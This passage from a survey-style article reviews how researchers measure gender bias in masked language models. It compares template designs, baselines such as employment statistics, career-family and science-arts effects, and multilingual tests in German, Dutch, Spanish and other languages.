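The job titles came from the salary records of Montgomery County, Maryland. Kurita and colleagues sorted 6,882 records by pay and kept the top 1,000 to represent prestigious work. The skills came from O*NET, an American database of occupations.

The same template gave about 80% for both good and bad traits, so most of the male lean in the job titles probably has the same source as the lean in the traits. The 88.5% result is therefore weaker evidence that BERT links well-paid work with men than it would be on its own.

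If the scores on each list follow a bell curve, the 80.0% of positive traits with scores above zero imply a centre 0.84 standard deviations above zero, and the 88.5% of well-paid jobs imply a centre at 1.20. By this rough calculation, the well-paid jobs lean 0.36 standard deviations further towards men than the positive traits do. The difference may reflect high pay, or it may occur with job titles in general. The other 5,882 salary records would have provided a comparison, but the published figures cover only the top 1,000.

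In *Stereotype and Skew* (2021), de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues distinguish a general preference for one gender, which they call "skew", from a preference that follows the job, which they call "stereotype". They used sentences from WinoBias, a test set from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018) that takes the majority gender in each of 40 occupations from American labour statistics. They hid the pronoun, recorded whether the model preferred "he" or "she", and left out sentences in which the two probabilities were less than ten points apart.

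Their skew and stereotype scores are differences in F1, which combines how many of the expected pronouns the model finds with how many of its choices are right. Skew is the difference in F1 between male and female pronouns. Stereotype is the difference in F1 between sentences in which the pronoun fits the job's majority gender and sentences in which it doesn't. The last column gives the skew after they divided each pronoun's probability by its prior, as Kurita and colleagues had proposed.

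| Model | Stereotype | Skew | Skew after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.3 | 61.2 | 53.8 |
| BERT, smaller | 17.3 | 43.8 | 41.6 |
| BERT, larger | 21.6 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 26.4 | 24.0 | 56.1 |
| ALBERT, largest | 31.4 | 23.5 | 24.6 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 32.8 | 9.2 (towards women) | 46.6 |

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues suggest a trade-off between skew and stereotype, since models with little skew have strong stereotypes. Part of this pattern follows from how the scores are calculated. A model that chose "he" every time would have a stereotype score of 0 and a skew of about 67, and DistilBERT comes close to that. Such a model may still give "she" a higher probability for nurses than for carpenters, but a strong overall preference for "he" hides this difference when the tester records only the more probable pronoun.

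The correction hardly reduced BERT's skew, and it turned the smaller RoBERTa's slight lean towards women into a large one towards men. This weakens the case for attributing Kurita and colleagues' percentages to BERT alone, because a row of masks can evidently add its own offset.

An offset can change direction for the same model. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, sorted occupations into three classes: more than 55% women, more than 55% men, or in between. Their descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that a model puts in the same class as the official statistics. Their normative score is the percentage for which the model gives each gender between 45% and 55%. For English, they averaged the probabilities of 28 gender words, including "He", "She" and "The aunts".

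On the American list, the smaller BERT had a normative score of 17.25 and a descriptive score of 43.29, and both sizes of RoBERTa had a descriptive score of 42.81. Touileb and colleagues call most of the descriptive scores adequate, but their breakdown shows that RoBERTa matched only female-dominated jobs. A program that always answered "female" would get the same score, which is the share of female-dominated jobs on the list. BERT scored only half a point above that. The same pattern occurs in *NorBench* (2023), a set of tests for Norwegian models, in which one model matched 34.06% of the jobs, all female-dominated.

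The smaller BERT leaned towards men in three of these studies and towards women in the fourth. The most likely cause of this difference is the mix of gender words, because an average of raw probabilities can depend on one or two common words. Whatever the cause, a lean in the same direction across all jobs is weaker evidence of job stereotypes than the differences between jobs in BEC-Pro and Bao's list.

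### Is an accurate prediction a bias?

If a model's odds for nurses matched the real share of women among nurses, some researchers would call it accurate and others biased.

The argument for calling such a model "accurate" is that it should use any information that improves its guess of a hidden word, including the fact that most nurses are women. Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "veridical", meaning true to the facts, and note that "bias" in machine learning just means prior information, which any system needs to act intelligently. On this view, the interesting errors are departures from the facts, such as BERT's preference for one gender in jobs held by about as many women as men.

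*Evaluating Large Language Models through Gender and Racial Stereotypes* (Malik, 2023) scores a model by the fraction of 99 professions for which its answer differs from a "ground truth". Annotators used grammar, census data and similar sources to label 66 professions neutral, 19 male and 14 female. BERT's answers matched the labels for 18 of the male professions, 12 of the female ones and none of the neutral ones. GPT-3.5, a later chat model, matched 91 of the 99 labels, but its instructions offered "neutral" as an answer, which makes the task much easier.

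Ground-truth labels can depend heavily on judgement. "Hairdresser" is labelled female and "nurse" neutral, yet in the figures that Bartl and colleagues used, women made up 92.3% of hairdressers and 88.9% of registered nurses. Under these labels, a model that favoured "she" for both would be counted as correct for "hairdresser" and biased for "nurse".

Bartl and colleagues argue, by contrast, that an association can lead to allocational harm whether or not it reflects real employment, because a hiring system built on it would not treat male and female candidates equally. The share of women among engineers does not show whether a particular applicant is a good engineer. Today's share may also result partly from past discrimination, and a system that reproduces that share would then help preserve it.

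A writing aid can exaggerate a gender imbalance even when its probabilities are accurate. If a job is 60% male and the aid always inserts the more likely pronoun, it writes "he" every time. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, found a similar exaggeration for managers. Women made up 38.5% of American managers but 5.18% of the managers mentioned in a large collection of web news, and the three pronoun-resolving programs in the study treated no managers as female.

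The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, because they have different tasks in mind. Employment figures are relevant when a system has to predict an unknown person's gender and the prediction has no consequences for that person, but not when the system already has information about the person or is used to judge something other than gender. Caliskan and colleagues allow for both positions. They reserve "stereotyped" for biases from parts of culture known to lead to harm and "prejudiced" for actions based on those biases, and they urge caution about using such systems to screen résumés.

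### Choosing the comparison

| Comparison | Suitable purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National share of workers | Using a model as evidence about society, or checking its guesses about unknown workers | Depends on country, year and job category |
| Share in the training text | Finding out whether the text or the training caused a lean | Counts are hard to obtain, and the text may itself be skewed |
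| Equal odds | Testing a model for uses in which gender should make no difference | Treats an accurate guess as an error |
| People's beliefs | Studying stereotypes | Depends on whom the researchers asked |

English is spoken in several countries, so a model's score can depend on which country's employment statistics are used. Touileb and colleagues gave the smaller BERT a descriptive score of 43.29 with American figures and 35.33 with British ones, largely because the American list contains a higher proportion of female-dominated jobs. For models of other languages, *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (2020) found that local and American statistics correlate strongly. Local statistics predicted the models' bias slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't significant. American figures are therefore a tolerable substitute where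 local ones are missing.

The training text is the fairest standard for judging the training procedure, since a model can't learn about female managers who are missing from that text. Rudinger and colleagues found that the share of women in news text correlated with their share in the workforce (0.67) but was systematically lower. One of their three programs, which relied on hand-written rules, followed the text (0.87) much more closely than the workforce (0.55). The program looked up the same text counts, so this is unsurprising, but it shows that a program can reproduce its sources faithfully and still misrepresent the workforce.

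Counting the men and women in each occupation across billions of words of text is laborious. *The SAME score* (2022) avoids this by retraining BERT on artificial sentences with a chosen share of male and female pronouns for each occupation, then checking the model's probabilities to confirm that it has learned those shares. The tester knows the correct shares exactly, but only for the artificial text.

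Equal odds are a suitable benchmark for a writing aid or a program that ranks applicants, where the tester wants the result to stay the same when the gender changes. The test should then use raw log odds, which include the offset.

People's beliefs about jobs are the natural standard for a study of stereotypes, and they can match a model's choices better than employment statistics do. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four chat models of that year sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. When the pronoun was "she", the models chose the stereotypically female job 6.8 times as often as the stereotypically male one. Their choices were closer to people's ratings of the jobs than to official statistics, but more skewed than both.

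The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to exaggerate or understate a gender imbalance. Suppose a model gives "he" ten times the probability of "she" for a manager. Rudinger and colleagues' figures imply 1.6 men per woman among American managers and 18 among the managers in web news. The model's ratio would be about six times the workforce ratio, ten times the ratio for equal odds, and little more than half the ratio in web news.

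## Science, doctorates, housework and childcare

Most published tests use job titles, partly because testers can compare them with employment statistics. Far fewer cover what people study, which degrees they hold or who looks after the children. The most detailed results on these subjects come from three studies by Bao, which compare career with family, science with the arts, and maths with the arts.

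### Career and family

Each sentence in the career study has the form "Most [MASK] ..." and ends with a phrase about work or family. Bao wrote nine pairs of endings and compared the probabilities of "men" and "women" in the blank, then those of "fathers" and "mothers". Across 12 models, this gives 864 probabilities.

The overall effect was 1.02. A positive effect means that the ratio of male to female words was higher with the career phrase than with the family phrase. The last column of the table undoes Bao's division by 1.414 and shows the ratio for the career phrase divided by the ratio for the family phrase.

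| Career phrase | Family phrase | Effect | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| lead teams | raise children | 1.32 | 6.5 |
| plan work projects | prepare family meals | 1.26 | 5.9 |
| develop their career | nurture their children | 1.14 | 5.0 |
| prioritize career goals | prioritize family needs | 1.08 | 4.6 |
| manage employees | care for children | 1.03 | 4.3 |
| seek to achieve professional goals | seek to satisfy children's needs | 0.87 | 3.4 |
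| provide support for their colleagues | provide support for their children | 0.86 | 3.4 |
| go to office | stay at home | 0.86 | 3.4 |
| get along with their colleagues | get along with their children | 0.81 | 3.1 |

All nine effects are in the same direction and each is statistically significant, but their order is much less certain. Bao's test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.30 for each pair, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 0.7 and 1.9 for the top pair and between 0.2 and 1.4 for the bottom one. Bao found no significant difference among the nine pairs, so the table is not evidence that the models link leading a team with men more strongly than they do going to the office.

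The last pair is among the most informative because changing only "children" to "colleagues" roughly tripled the ratio of male to female words.

The effect was nearly the same for "fathers" and "mothers" as for "men" and "women". A test that used only "men" and "women" might partly measure the fact that "men", unlike "women" or "fathers", can mean people in general. Writers may also mention children more often when they describe women, so a model might link women with family simply because more of the women in its training text are parents. The parent words rule out this explanation, because fathers and mothers are all parents and the effect did not shrink. The study could still have missed a moderate difference between the two word pairs, since its standard errors allow for a true gap of up to about 0.4.

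The overall figure describes parenthood better than housework, because six of the nine family phrases mention children and only "prepare family meals" names a chore. The phrase that comes closest to describing a stay-at-home parent is "stay at home", which can also mean not going out for the evening.

### Science and maths against the arts

For the other two studies, Bao completed "Most [MASK] are interested in ..." and "Most [MASK] are good at ..." with single words. The science words were sciences, technology, astronomy, physics, chemistry and experiment. The maths words were maths, numbers, algebra, calculus, geometry and computation. Bao compared both lists with a third list of arts, dance, drama, music, poetry and literature. Bao also used "boys" and "girls" as well as "men" and "women".

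| Contrast | Interest | Ability | Overall | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths against arts | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Science against arts | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.6 |

The 12 models linked maths with men, as they did science, in sentences about both interest and ability. The differences between interest and ability could easily be due to chance, and they went in opposite directions for maths and science. "Boys" and "girls" gave much the same results as "men" and "women".

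These effects are less than half the size of the one for career and family. Bao used the same models and the same unit throughout, which makes the effects comparable in that respect, but the size of an effect also depends on both sides of the contrast. People strongly associate caring for children with women, whereas the arts list mixes dance with music and literature, in which many famous figures are men. The science list also leans towards the physical sciences and leaves out biology and psychology. A test of physics against dance might well give a larger effect, and a test of biology against music a smaller one.

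The science and maths results also depend more on averaging over many models. Bao calculated how closely a single model's log probabilities agreed with those of the others, on a scale where values above 0.60 count as good. Agreement was 0.68 for career and family, but 0.36 for maths and 0.35 for science. A test of just one model could therefore easily give a different result for science.

### Why the effect sizes do not form one ranking

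Kurita and colleagues covered the same three themes in 2019 with a single BERT model. Their sentences used "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women" as subjects, followed by "likes" or "is interested in" and a word from the older embedding test. All three effects were significant at the 1% level. The table lists them alongside Bao's effects and two sets of earlier results that Bao includes for comparison.

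| Contrast | Bao, 12 models | Kurita and colleagues, one BERT model | Word embeddings (GloVe) | People (Implicit Association Test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career against family | 1.02 | 1.126 | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Science against arts | 0.32 | 0.957 | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| Maths against arts | 0.44 | 0.850 | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The two studies use different divisors, so Kurita and colleagues' effect size measures how cleanly the two lists of words separate, while Bao's measures how far apart they are. The threefold difference in the second row therefore doesn't mean that Kurita and colleagues found a science stereotype three times as strong as the one Bao found.

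Suppose, for example, that two science words have scores of 0.2 and 0.3, and two arts words have scores of 0 and 0.1. The averages differ by 0.2, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.13, so Kurita and colleagues' method gives an effect of about 1.5. If every score were ten times as large, the standard deviation would also be ten times as large, and the effect would still be about 1.5. Dividing by Bao's constant instead would give 0.14 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. Compared with the arts words, the science words would raise the ratio of men to women by about 20% in the first case and make it about seven times as high in the second.

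Even the three numbers in Kurita and colleagues' column are hard to rank by strength, because each has its own standard deviation. Converting them into ratios, as in the earlier tables for Bao's effects, would require those standard deviations.

The sentences also measure different things. A person can like children without looking after any, so "likes" is a weaker test of family roles than "care for children" or "prepare family meals". The two studies still support the same direction of association on all three themes, despite using different sentences and baselines.

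### Doctorates and professors

Few tests use sentences about doctorates. Kaneko and Bollegala used sentences about John and Mary completing a PhD as an example to explain their scoring formula, not as a result. Most of the evidence that seems relevant is about job titles or fields of study.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the model leaned heavily male for occupations that require more education, such as "legislator", "banker" and "professor emeritus". GPT-3 is not a masked model. "Professor emeritus" is also a poor example, because "emeritus" is a masculine form and a retired woman may use "emerita". Retired professors also began their careers decades ago, when universities employed fewer women. The result for this phrase is therefore weak evidence of a model's gender associations for professors in general, and weaker evidence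 for people with doctorates.

"Professor" can look like a male or a female role depending on the role it is paired with. Kotek and colleagues paired the professor with a teaching assistant, which makes "professor" the senior role. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested chat models in Italian, paired the professor with a principal. When the prompt contained "she", Google's Gemini always chose the professor. This may be partly because the Italian word "professore" also covers secondary-school teachers. Both tests compare rank within a pair, so neither can show how strongly a model links a professorship with men.

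Research on degree subjects has studied models' recommendations rather than using fill-in-the-blank tests. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) prompted versions of Llama and Gemma, two families of text-generating models, to suggest university programmes. The models steered men towards engineering, and women and transgender people towards social policy. Many of the social-policy suggestions remained even when the prompt stressed a strong background in engineering. A model could have this bias about subjects without linking doctorates with either sex.

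Published results for "doctor" mostly concern physicians. Hossain and colleagues list the word with "physician" under medicine. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) used sentences that mention both a doctor and a patient, which makes the medical meaning clear. It found female pronouns more probable when the blank referred to the patient than when it referred to the doctor. The pairs below test physicians and people with doctorates separately.

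| What the sentence tests | Sentence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | [MASK] is a doctor at the local hospital. | [MASK] is a porter at the local hospital. |
| Degree | [MASK] has a doctorate in history. | [MASK] has a diploma in history. |
| Study in progress | [MASK] is studying for a doctorate in history. | [MASK] is studying for a diploma in history. |
| Academic job | [MASK] is a professor of history. | [MASK] is a librarian in a history department. |

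A tester can check which meaning a model gives to "doctor" in a sentence without such clues by masking a different word. If the top words for "The doctor spent the morning with a [MASK]" include "patient" but not "student" or "colleague", the model is probably using the medical meaning. The title "Dr" before a surname is ambiguous in the same way.

Testing a single subject is not enough, because the effect of the degree may vary with the field. In the invented example below, the tester compares two subjects at both levels.

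| Subject | "he" : "she" with a doctorate | "he" : "she" with a diploma | Effect of the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 1.3 |
| Nursing | 1 : 1 | 1 : 3 | 3.0 |

The logarithms in the last column average 0.69, so a doctorate doubles the ratio of "he" to "she" on average. The subject has a larger effect, since the ratio for chemistry is four times as high as for nursing among doctorates and nine times as high among diplomas. A tester who used only chemistry would conclude that the degree hardly matters. Comparing a doctorate in chemistry with a diploma in nursing would mix the two effects into a single factor of 12.

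The real figure to compare with "has a doctorate" is the share of women among all doctorate holders, while for "is studying for a doctorate" it is the share of women among current doctoral students.

### The dishes and a woman's place

BERTIN is a Spanish model of the RoBERTa type. In *BERTIN* (2022), de la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues list its five most probable words for the blank in several sentences about men and women, including examples about home life. For "Dile a tu [MASK] que hay que fregar los platos", which they translate as "Tell your [MASK] to do the dishes", the words were, in order, son, mother, boss, partner and mother-in-law.

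The researchers count this among the results that were more neutral than they expected, since "son" comes first. The list has two male words, two female words and "partner", which can be either. However, the Spanish sentence doesn't make clear who will wash the dishes, because "hay que" means only that something has to be done. The words in the blank are people the speaker might tell, at home or at work, that the dishes need washing, which may be why "boss" appears. A sentence about the person who does the washing, such as "My [MASK] washes the dishes", would be a better test of housework. Running the original sentence with another task, such as washing the car, would also show whether "mother" and "mother-in-law" drop down the list.

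The sentences about a woman's and a man's "place" produced a clearer difference:

| Rank | El lugar de la mujer está en la [MASK] (A woman's place is in the ...) | El lugar del hombre está en la [MASK] (A man's place is in the ...) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | casa (house, home) | calle (street) |
| 2 | cama (bed) | ciudad (city) |
| 3 | tierra (earth) | Tierra (Earth) |
| 4 | calle (street) | tierra (earth) |
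| 5 | vida (life) | casa (house, home) |

De la Rosa and colleagues contrast the woman at home or in bed with the man free to roam the streets and the city. The word order supports this contrast, because "casa" ranks first for the woman and fifth for the man, and the ranks are reversed for "calle". But both words are in both lists, and without probabilities we can't tell whether the differences are large. The most striking difference is "bed", which ranks second for the woman and is missing from the man's list.

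The two sentences are also poorly matched. "A woman's place is in the home" is an old saying, and writers often quote it to reject it. A model that has learned the saying will predict "casa" whether the writers in its training data endorsed it or rejected it. No saying about a man's place is equally familiar. The article "la" limits the natural answers to feminine nouns, which excludes "trabajo" (work) for both sexes, so the sentences can't compare home with work.

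De la Rosa and colleagues call their analysis quick and shallow, and some of their other results ran against the stereotype. For example, pink was not among the five words for a girl's favourite colour, which were red, white, blue, green and orange. Their examples are a good source of ideas for a test with matched sentences and published probabilities, but there are too few of them to measure how BERTIN treats housework.

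### Sentences about caring and staying at home

Larger collections include caring, but often as a character trait. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) introduced GEST, a collection of first-person sentences that each express a stereotype, and used it to test English masked models. Under the heading "Women are empathetic and caring", it includes "I hosted the event at home and served the guests myself" and a sentence about meeting people through volunteering. Other sentences mention cleaning and washing.

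English sentences with "I" do not reveal the speaker's sex, so a tester needs to add a blank that does. *EuroGEST* (2025), which extends the collection to other languages, puts each sentence in quotation marks and adds "the man said" or "the woman said", or the same ending with a pronoun. This frame works for almost any activity, from ironing to repairing a roof, but it measures who would talk about the activity, which may not be who does it. A man who irons his own shirts might mention it because he finds it unusual. The "caring" group also includes hosting guests, volunteering and helping with other people's problems, which are quite different from daily housework, so the group's average is weak evidence about who cooks and cleans.

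Some job sentences could also test for stereotypes about childcare. A researcher could keep the job fixed and compare two sentences from the list in *The SAME score*, the one about picking up [MASK] children from school and "the OCCUPATION started [MASK] new position on monday". If "her" is more likely relative to "his" in the school sentence, the job can't explain the difference. "The OCCUPATION likes to keep [MASK] workplace clean" would allow a similar comparison for tidiness, although keeping a workplace clean is not housework.

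Other sentences add a second stereotype. Kotek and colleagues' list includes "The farmer got along so well with the housekeeper that she proposed marriage". A housekeeper is a paid worker, and the sentence also involves the convention that men propose. If a chat model's answer is that "she" refers to the housekeeper, the choice may reflect the two jobs. The convention about proposals conflicts with either reading, because a woman proposes in both.

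Survey research offers a better way to choose topics. In *Improving Stance Detection by Leveraging Measurement Knowledge from Social Sciences* (2022), Fang, Giachanou and Bagheri point out that a valid measure of attitudes to traditional gender roles has to cover career, childcare, housework and education. They needed such a measure to find political tweets in favour of traditional roles with a Dutch version of BERT. They first used a single general statement, then 11 questions from an established survey. The survey questions raised the number of tweets that really were in favour from one to seven among the ten the model rated highest, and from 22 to 42 among the top 100. The method was still not accurate overall, since neither version ranked the political parties in line with their voters' attitudes.

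One statement Fang and colleagues quote is that family life suffers if the mother has a full-time job. This is easy to turn into the test sentence "Family life suffers if the [MASK] has a full-time job", with "mother" and "father" as the options. A suitable comparison would be "Family life suffers if the [MASK] has a serious illness", which keeps the harm to the family but removes the job. This pair tests a belief about what parents ought to do, whereas Bao's "stay at home" describes what they do. Researchers can compare descriptions of housework and childcare with time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend their day.

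Description and storytelling need separate tests, as studies of text-generating models show. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) found chores and housewives in the to-do lists that models wrote for South Asian women, while *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models shifted towards male characters in stories about cooking and playing with children.

### Objects and actions instead of job titles

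A newer approach is to examine words besides the job title in sentences about work. For *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) built a collection of 2,511 sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him", with versions for "her" and "them". ChatGPT drafted the sentences, and three people corrected them and marked the job, the object and the verb in each.

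Their simplest experiment is the most useful for housework. They replaced the job with "someone" and measured the change with GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, which could handle these sentences because the pronoun comes last. The share of "her" rose from 53% to 65% in the recipe sentence and from 48% to 60% over the whole collection. The job titles had therefore made "him" more likely, while the rest of the sentence favoured "her". A recipe without a chef may suggest cooking at home, but the sentence doesn't mention this. It is also unclear whether the person who mentions the recipe created it, so "him" need not refer to the chef.

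Sabir and Sharma also report that object nouns lean towards women and action verbs towards men. To get this result, they adjusted each pronoun's probability with word embeddings:

adjusted score = P(pronoun | sentence)^(1 − similarity)

The similarity is between the pronoun and the noun or verb. Probabilities are below 1, so a smaller exponent makes them larger. Suppose GPT-2 gives "him" and "her" 10% each, and the embeddings give "recipe" a similarity of 0.2 to "him" and 0.3 to "her". The adjusted scores are 0.1^0.8 = 0.158 for "him" and 0.1^0.7 = 0.200 for "her", which raises the share of "her" from 50% to 56%. The adjustment adds the embeddings' associations to the language model's own.

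The result depends on the embeddings used to compute similarity. In the table, GN-GloVe and DD-GloVe are versions of GloVe altered to reduce gender bias.

| Embeddings | Share of "her", adjusted for the noun | Share of "her", adjusted for the verb |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 53% | 54% |
| GloVe | 53% | 45% |
| fastText | 64% | 49% |
| GN-GloVe | 55% | 47% |
| DD-GloVe | 55% | 52% |

The claim about nouns is better supported than the one about verbs. The nouns favour "her" with all five embeddings, while the verbs favour "him" with only three, and with fastText the difference is tiny. In the sentences with "someone", both the nouns and the verbs favour "her" throughout.

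For BERT, Sabir and Sharma give only a baseline for the sentences with jobs, 67% for "him" and 32% for "her". A tester could repeat the "someone" experiment with a masked model and no embeddings by comparing the raw log odds for "Someone mentioned that the soup was made by [MASK]" and "Someone mentioned that the shelf was made by [MASK]". Only the object changes, so the difference in log odds would measure its effect directly.

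## Languages with grammatical gender, and pronouns beyond he and she

Most English job names fit both sexes, so "[MASK] is a teacher" allows either "he" or "she". In German, a test sentence has to use either "Lehrer" for a man or "Lehrerin" for a woman. "[MASK] ist Lehrerin" can take "sie" (she) but hardly "er" (he), whatever the model has learned about teachers. In French and Spanish, articles and many adjectives also change with gender, so a single "une" or "una" can determine the answer. Words that give away the gender, as "headmaster" does in English, are therefore normal in all three languages.

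### A German test that measured word endings

Bartl and colleagues made a German version of their English job sentences. They translated each job into a masculine and a feminine form and matched the form to the person's gender, so "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau, hatte einen guten Arbeitstag" (My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work) uses a different job name from the sentence about a father. As in English, they measured how much the log probability of the person word rose when they unmasked the job.

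| Jobs | Female words | Male words | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | 2.05 | 1.34 | −0.71 |
| Balanced | 2.14 | 1.36 | −0.78 |
| Male-dominated | 2.14 | 1.46 | −0.68 |

In English, the last column was −1.18 for the female-dominated jobs and 0.99 for the male-dominated jobs. In German it hardly changed, and female words scored lowest with the female-dominated jobs, where a stereotype would have given them their highest score. The gap between female and male words was statistically significant in all three groups, but it reflects grammar and doesn't measure stereotypes.

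Bartl and colleagues attribute the gap to the feminine ending, usually "-in", which marks the person as a woman. The masculine form has no such ending and is a weaker clue. Both scores may be so high because the researchers hid "Mutter" but left "Meine" (my), whose ending already shows that the noun is feminine. When the job is hidden too, "Meine [MASK]" could continue with "Meinung" (opinion) as easily as with a relative. Naming any job rules out such words and makes "Mutter" more probable.

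### Dutch pronouns and a control template

Dutch marks gender less than German. Many jobs have an unmarked, historically masculine name that speakers now use for everyone, so a test can stay closer to the English design. In *RobBERT*, Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2020) introduced a Dutch model of the RoBERTa type and tested it with a list of professions for which an earlier study had collected people's gender associations. They translated the list from English and preferred inclusive names, such as "advocaat" for a lawyer over the feminine "advocate". Then they compared how highly the model ranked the male and female pronouns for the blank.

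The male pronoun ranked higher for every job except "actrice" (actress), even for jobs with a gendered suffix. But its lead still tended to be larger for jobs that people link with men than for jobs that they link with women.

Delobelle and colleagues also used a control template, "[MASK] goes to a ROLE". Someone who goes to a dentist is usually not that dentist, so the job should not affect the pronoun. The male pronoun was more likely in every case, but its lead no longer followed the jobs' gender associations. The association in the other templates therefore depends on the pronoun and the job referring to the same person. The general male lead has some other cause, and the researchers suspect that the training text contains more about men.

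A control like this could also replace the row of masks in the prior correction, because it is a natural sentence that keeps the job name. It works less well for jobs such as astronaut, because people rarely go to one.

The evidence is limited because ranks don't show how far apart two probabilities are, and because the gender associations came from ratings of English words. The Dutch pronoun "zij" can also mean either "she" or "they", although a singular verb shows that it means "she". Dutch also has an unstressed form of "she", "ze", so a test that counts only "zij" would overstate the lead of male pronouns over female ones.

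A newer Dutch study, *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026), examined what happens when the sentence states the person's gender. The researchers trained a small BERT on 26 million words from Dutch books and gave it sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (The woman is a plumber), with no words masked. They then used a classifier to decide whether the embedding of the job name lay on the male or the female side.

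| Sentence about a woman | Unmarked job name | Job name with feminine suffix |
|---|---|---|
| In a mostly female job | 60% female | 97% female |
| In a mostly male job | 9% female | 83% female |

The suffix had a much larger effect than the word "vrouw". Klein and colleagues conclude that unmarked names default to male, although stereotypes matter too. For men in mostly female jobs, the embedding came out male only 40% of the time. The 9% doesn't prove that the model would call the plumber "he", because the model could predict a later pronoun correctly even if the embedding of "loodgieter" didn't record the subject's gender. The model was also trained on less than 1% as much text as the original BERT.

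### Sentences that do not start as English templates

A test translated from English keeps the assumptions of the original. Klein and colleagues mention a project that translated CrowS-Pairs into seven more languages and found that some of its stereotypes could not be translated.

Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, used existing translations instead of writing new sentences. They looked for English sentences with male or female words, took their translations in eight other languages and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. This method depends on the translations keeping the gender of the English sentences. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, checked this with lists of gender words for each language. They found a matching word in 91.7% of the German translations,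 but in only 36.6% of the Japanese and 19.0% of the Arabic. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject, and Arabic words take so many forms that a list misses most of them.

Yu and colleagues kept English, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, and worked within each language separately. Three native speakers reviewed each list of gender words, and the researchers dropped the German "sie" because it can also mean "you". They then swapped the gender word in sentences that had exactly one, so "The waitress came over" became "The waiter came over". They also changed surrounding words where the grammar required it, such as "ein" before "Mann" to "eine" before "Frau". About a fifth of the German sentences contained such words.

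This removes the templates but not all the English influence. The word lists began as machine translations from English, and the sentences came from translated subtitles of TED talks.

The table shows three scores from the study. The first two give the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the male sentence a higher probability. They differ in whether the swapped word comes from the list or, where possible, from the model's predictions. The third directly compares the probabilities of the male and female words in the blank.

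| Language | Word from the list | Word from the model | Direct comparison | Male share of the source sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.4 | 45.5 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Chinese | 46.4 | 53.2 | 89.6 | 63.7 |
| German | 52.3 | 55.4 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Portuguese | 51.8 | 61.0 | 73.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 41.7 | 50.7 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

The first two scores differ on the direction of the bias in three of the five languages. The direct comparison follows the source sentences, probably because a sentence originally about a man often contains other clues to his gender, which a good model will use. All the scores average over every topic in the talks, so none of them shows which roles a model links with women.

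### Hurtful completions in six languages

In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) had native speakers check their templates in Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Romanian. They combined 28 words for people, half male and half female, with 15 sentence endings such as "dreams of being a [MASK]", which gave 420 sentences in each of these languages and in English. For each sentence, they looked up as many as 20 of the model's completions in HurtLex, a multilingual dictionary of offensive words.

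On average, 4.3% of the completions were hurtful. Words for sexual promiscuity made up 9% of the completions about women, and words for homosexuality made up 4% of those about men. These averages include left-to-right GPT-2 models. The BERT models alone gave the following percentages:

| Language | Prostitution, women | Prostitution, men | Homosexuality, women | Homosexuality, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
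| Italian | 8.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| English | 5.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| French | 8.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Spanish | 8.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Portuguese | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Romanian | 8.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The result for women holds in all six languages. The result for men is much weaker in the masked models and reverses in English and Spanish. Much of the 4% average comes from the French and Italian GPT-2 models, at 15.7% and 10.1%.

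Grammar may add to the difference for women. In "La donna sogna di essere una [MASK]" (The woman dreams of being a ...), only a feminine noun can follow the article "una", and Nozza and colleagues point out that all these languages have more words for a promiscuous woman than for a promiscuous man. But English has a gap of almost five to one even though its articles don't mark gender.

Gender endings also affected the counting. HurtLex lists many insults only in the masculine; for example, it has the Italian "cretino" (moron) but not "cretina". The finding that men received more derogatory words than women (12.3% against 9.2%) is therefore unreliable. The category for homosexuality also counts sentences such as "he is gay", which is not in itself an insult.

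### He or she as a forced choice

A score that compares only "he" with "she" leaves out every other word that could fill the blank. Suppose that in "The nurse finished [MASK] shift" one model gives "his" and "her" 40% each and "their" 5%, while another gives "his" and "her" 10% each and "their" 70%. The log odds of "his" against "her" are zero for both models, but a writing aid based on the second would usually avoid guessing the nurse's gender.

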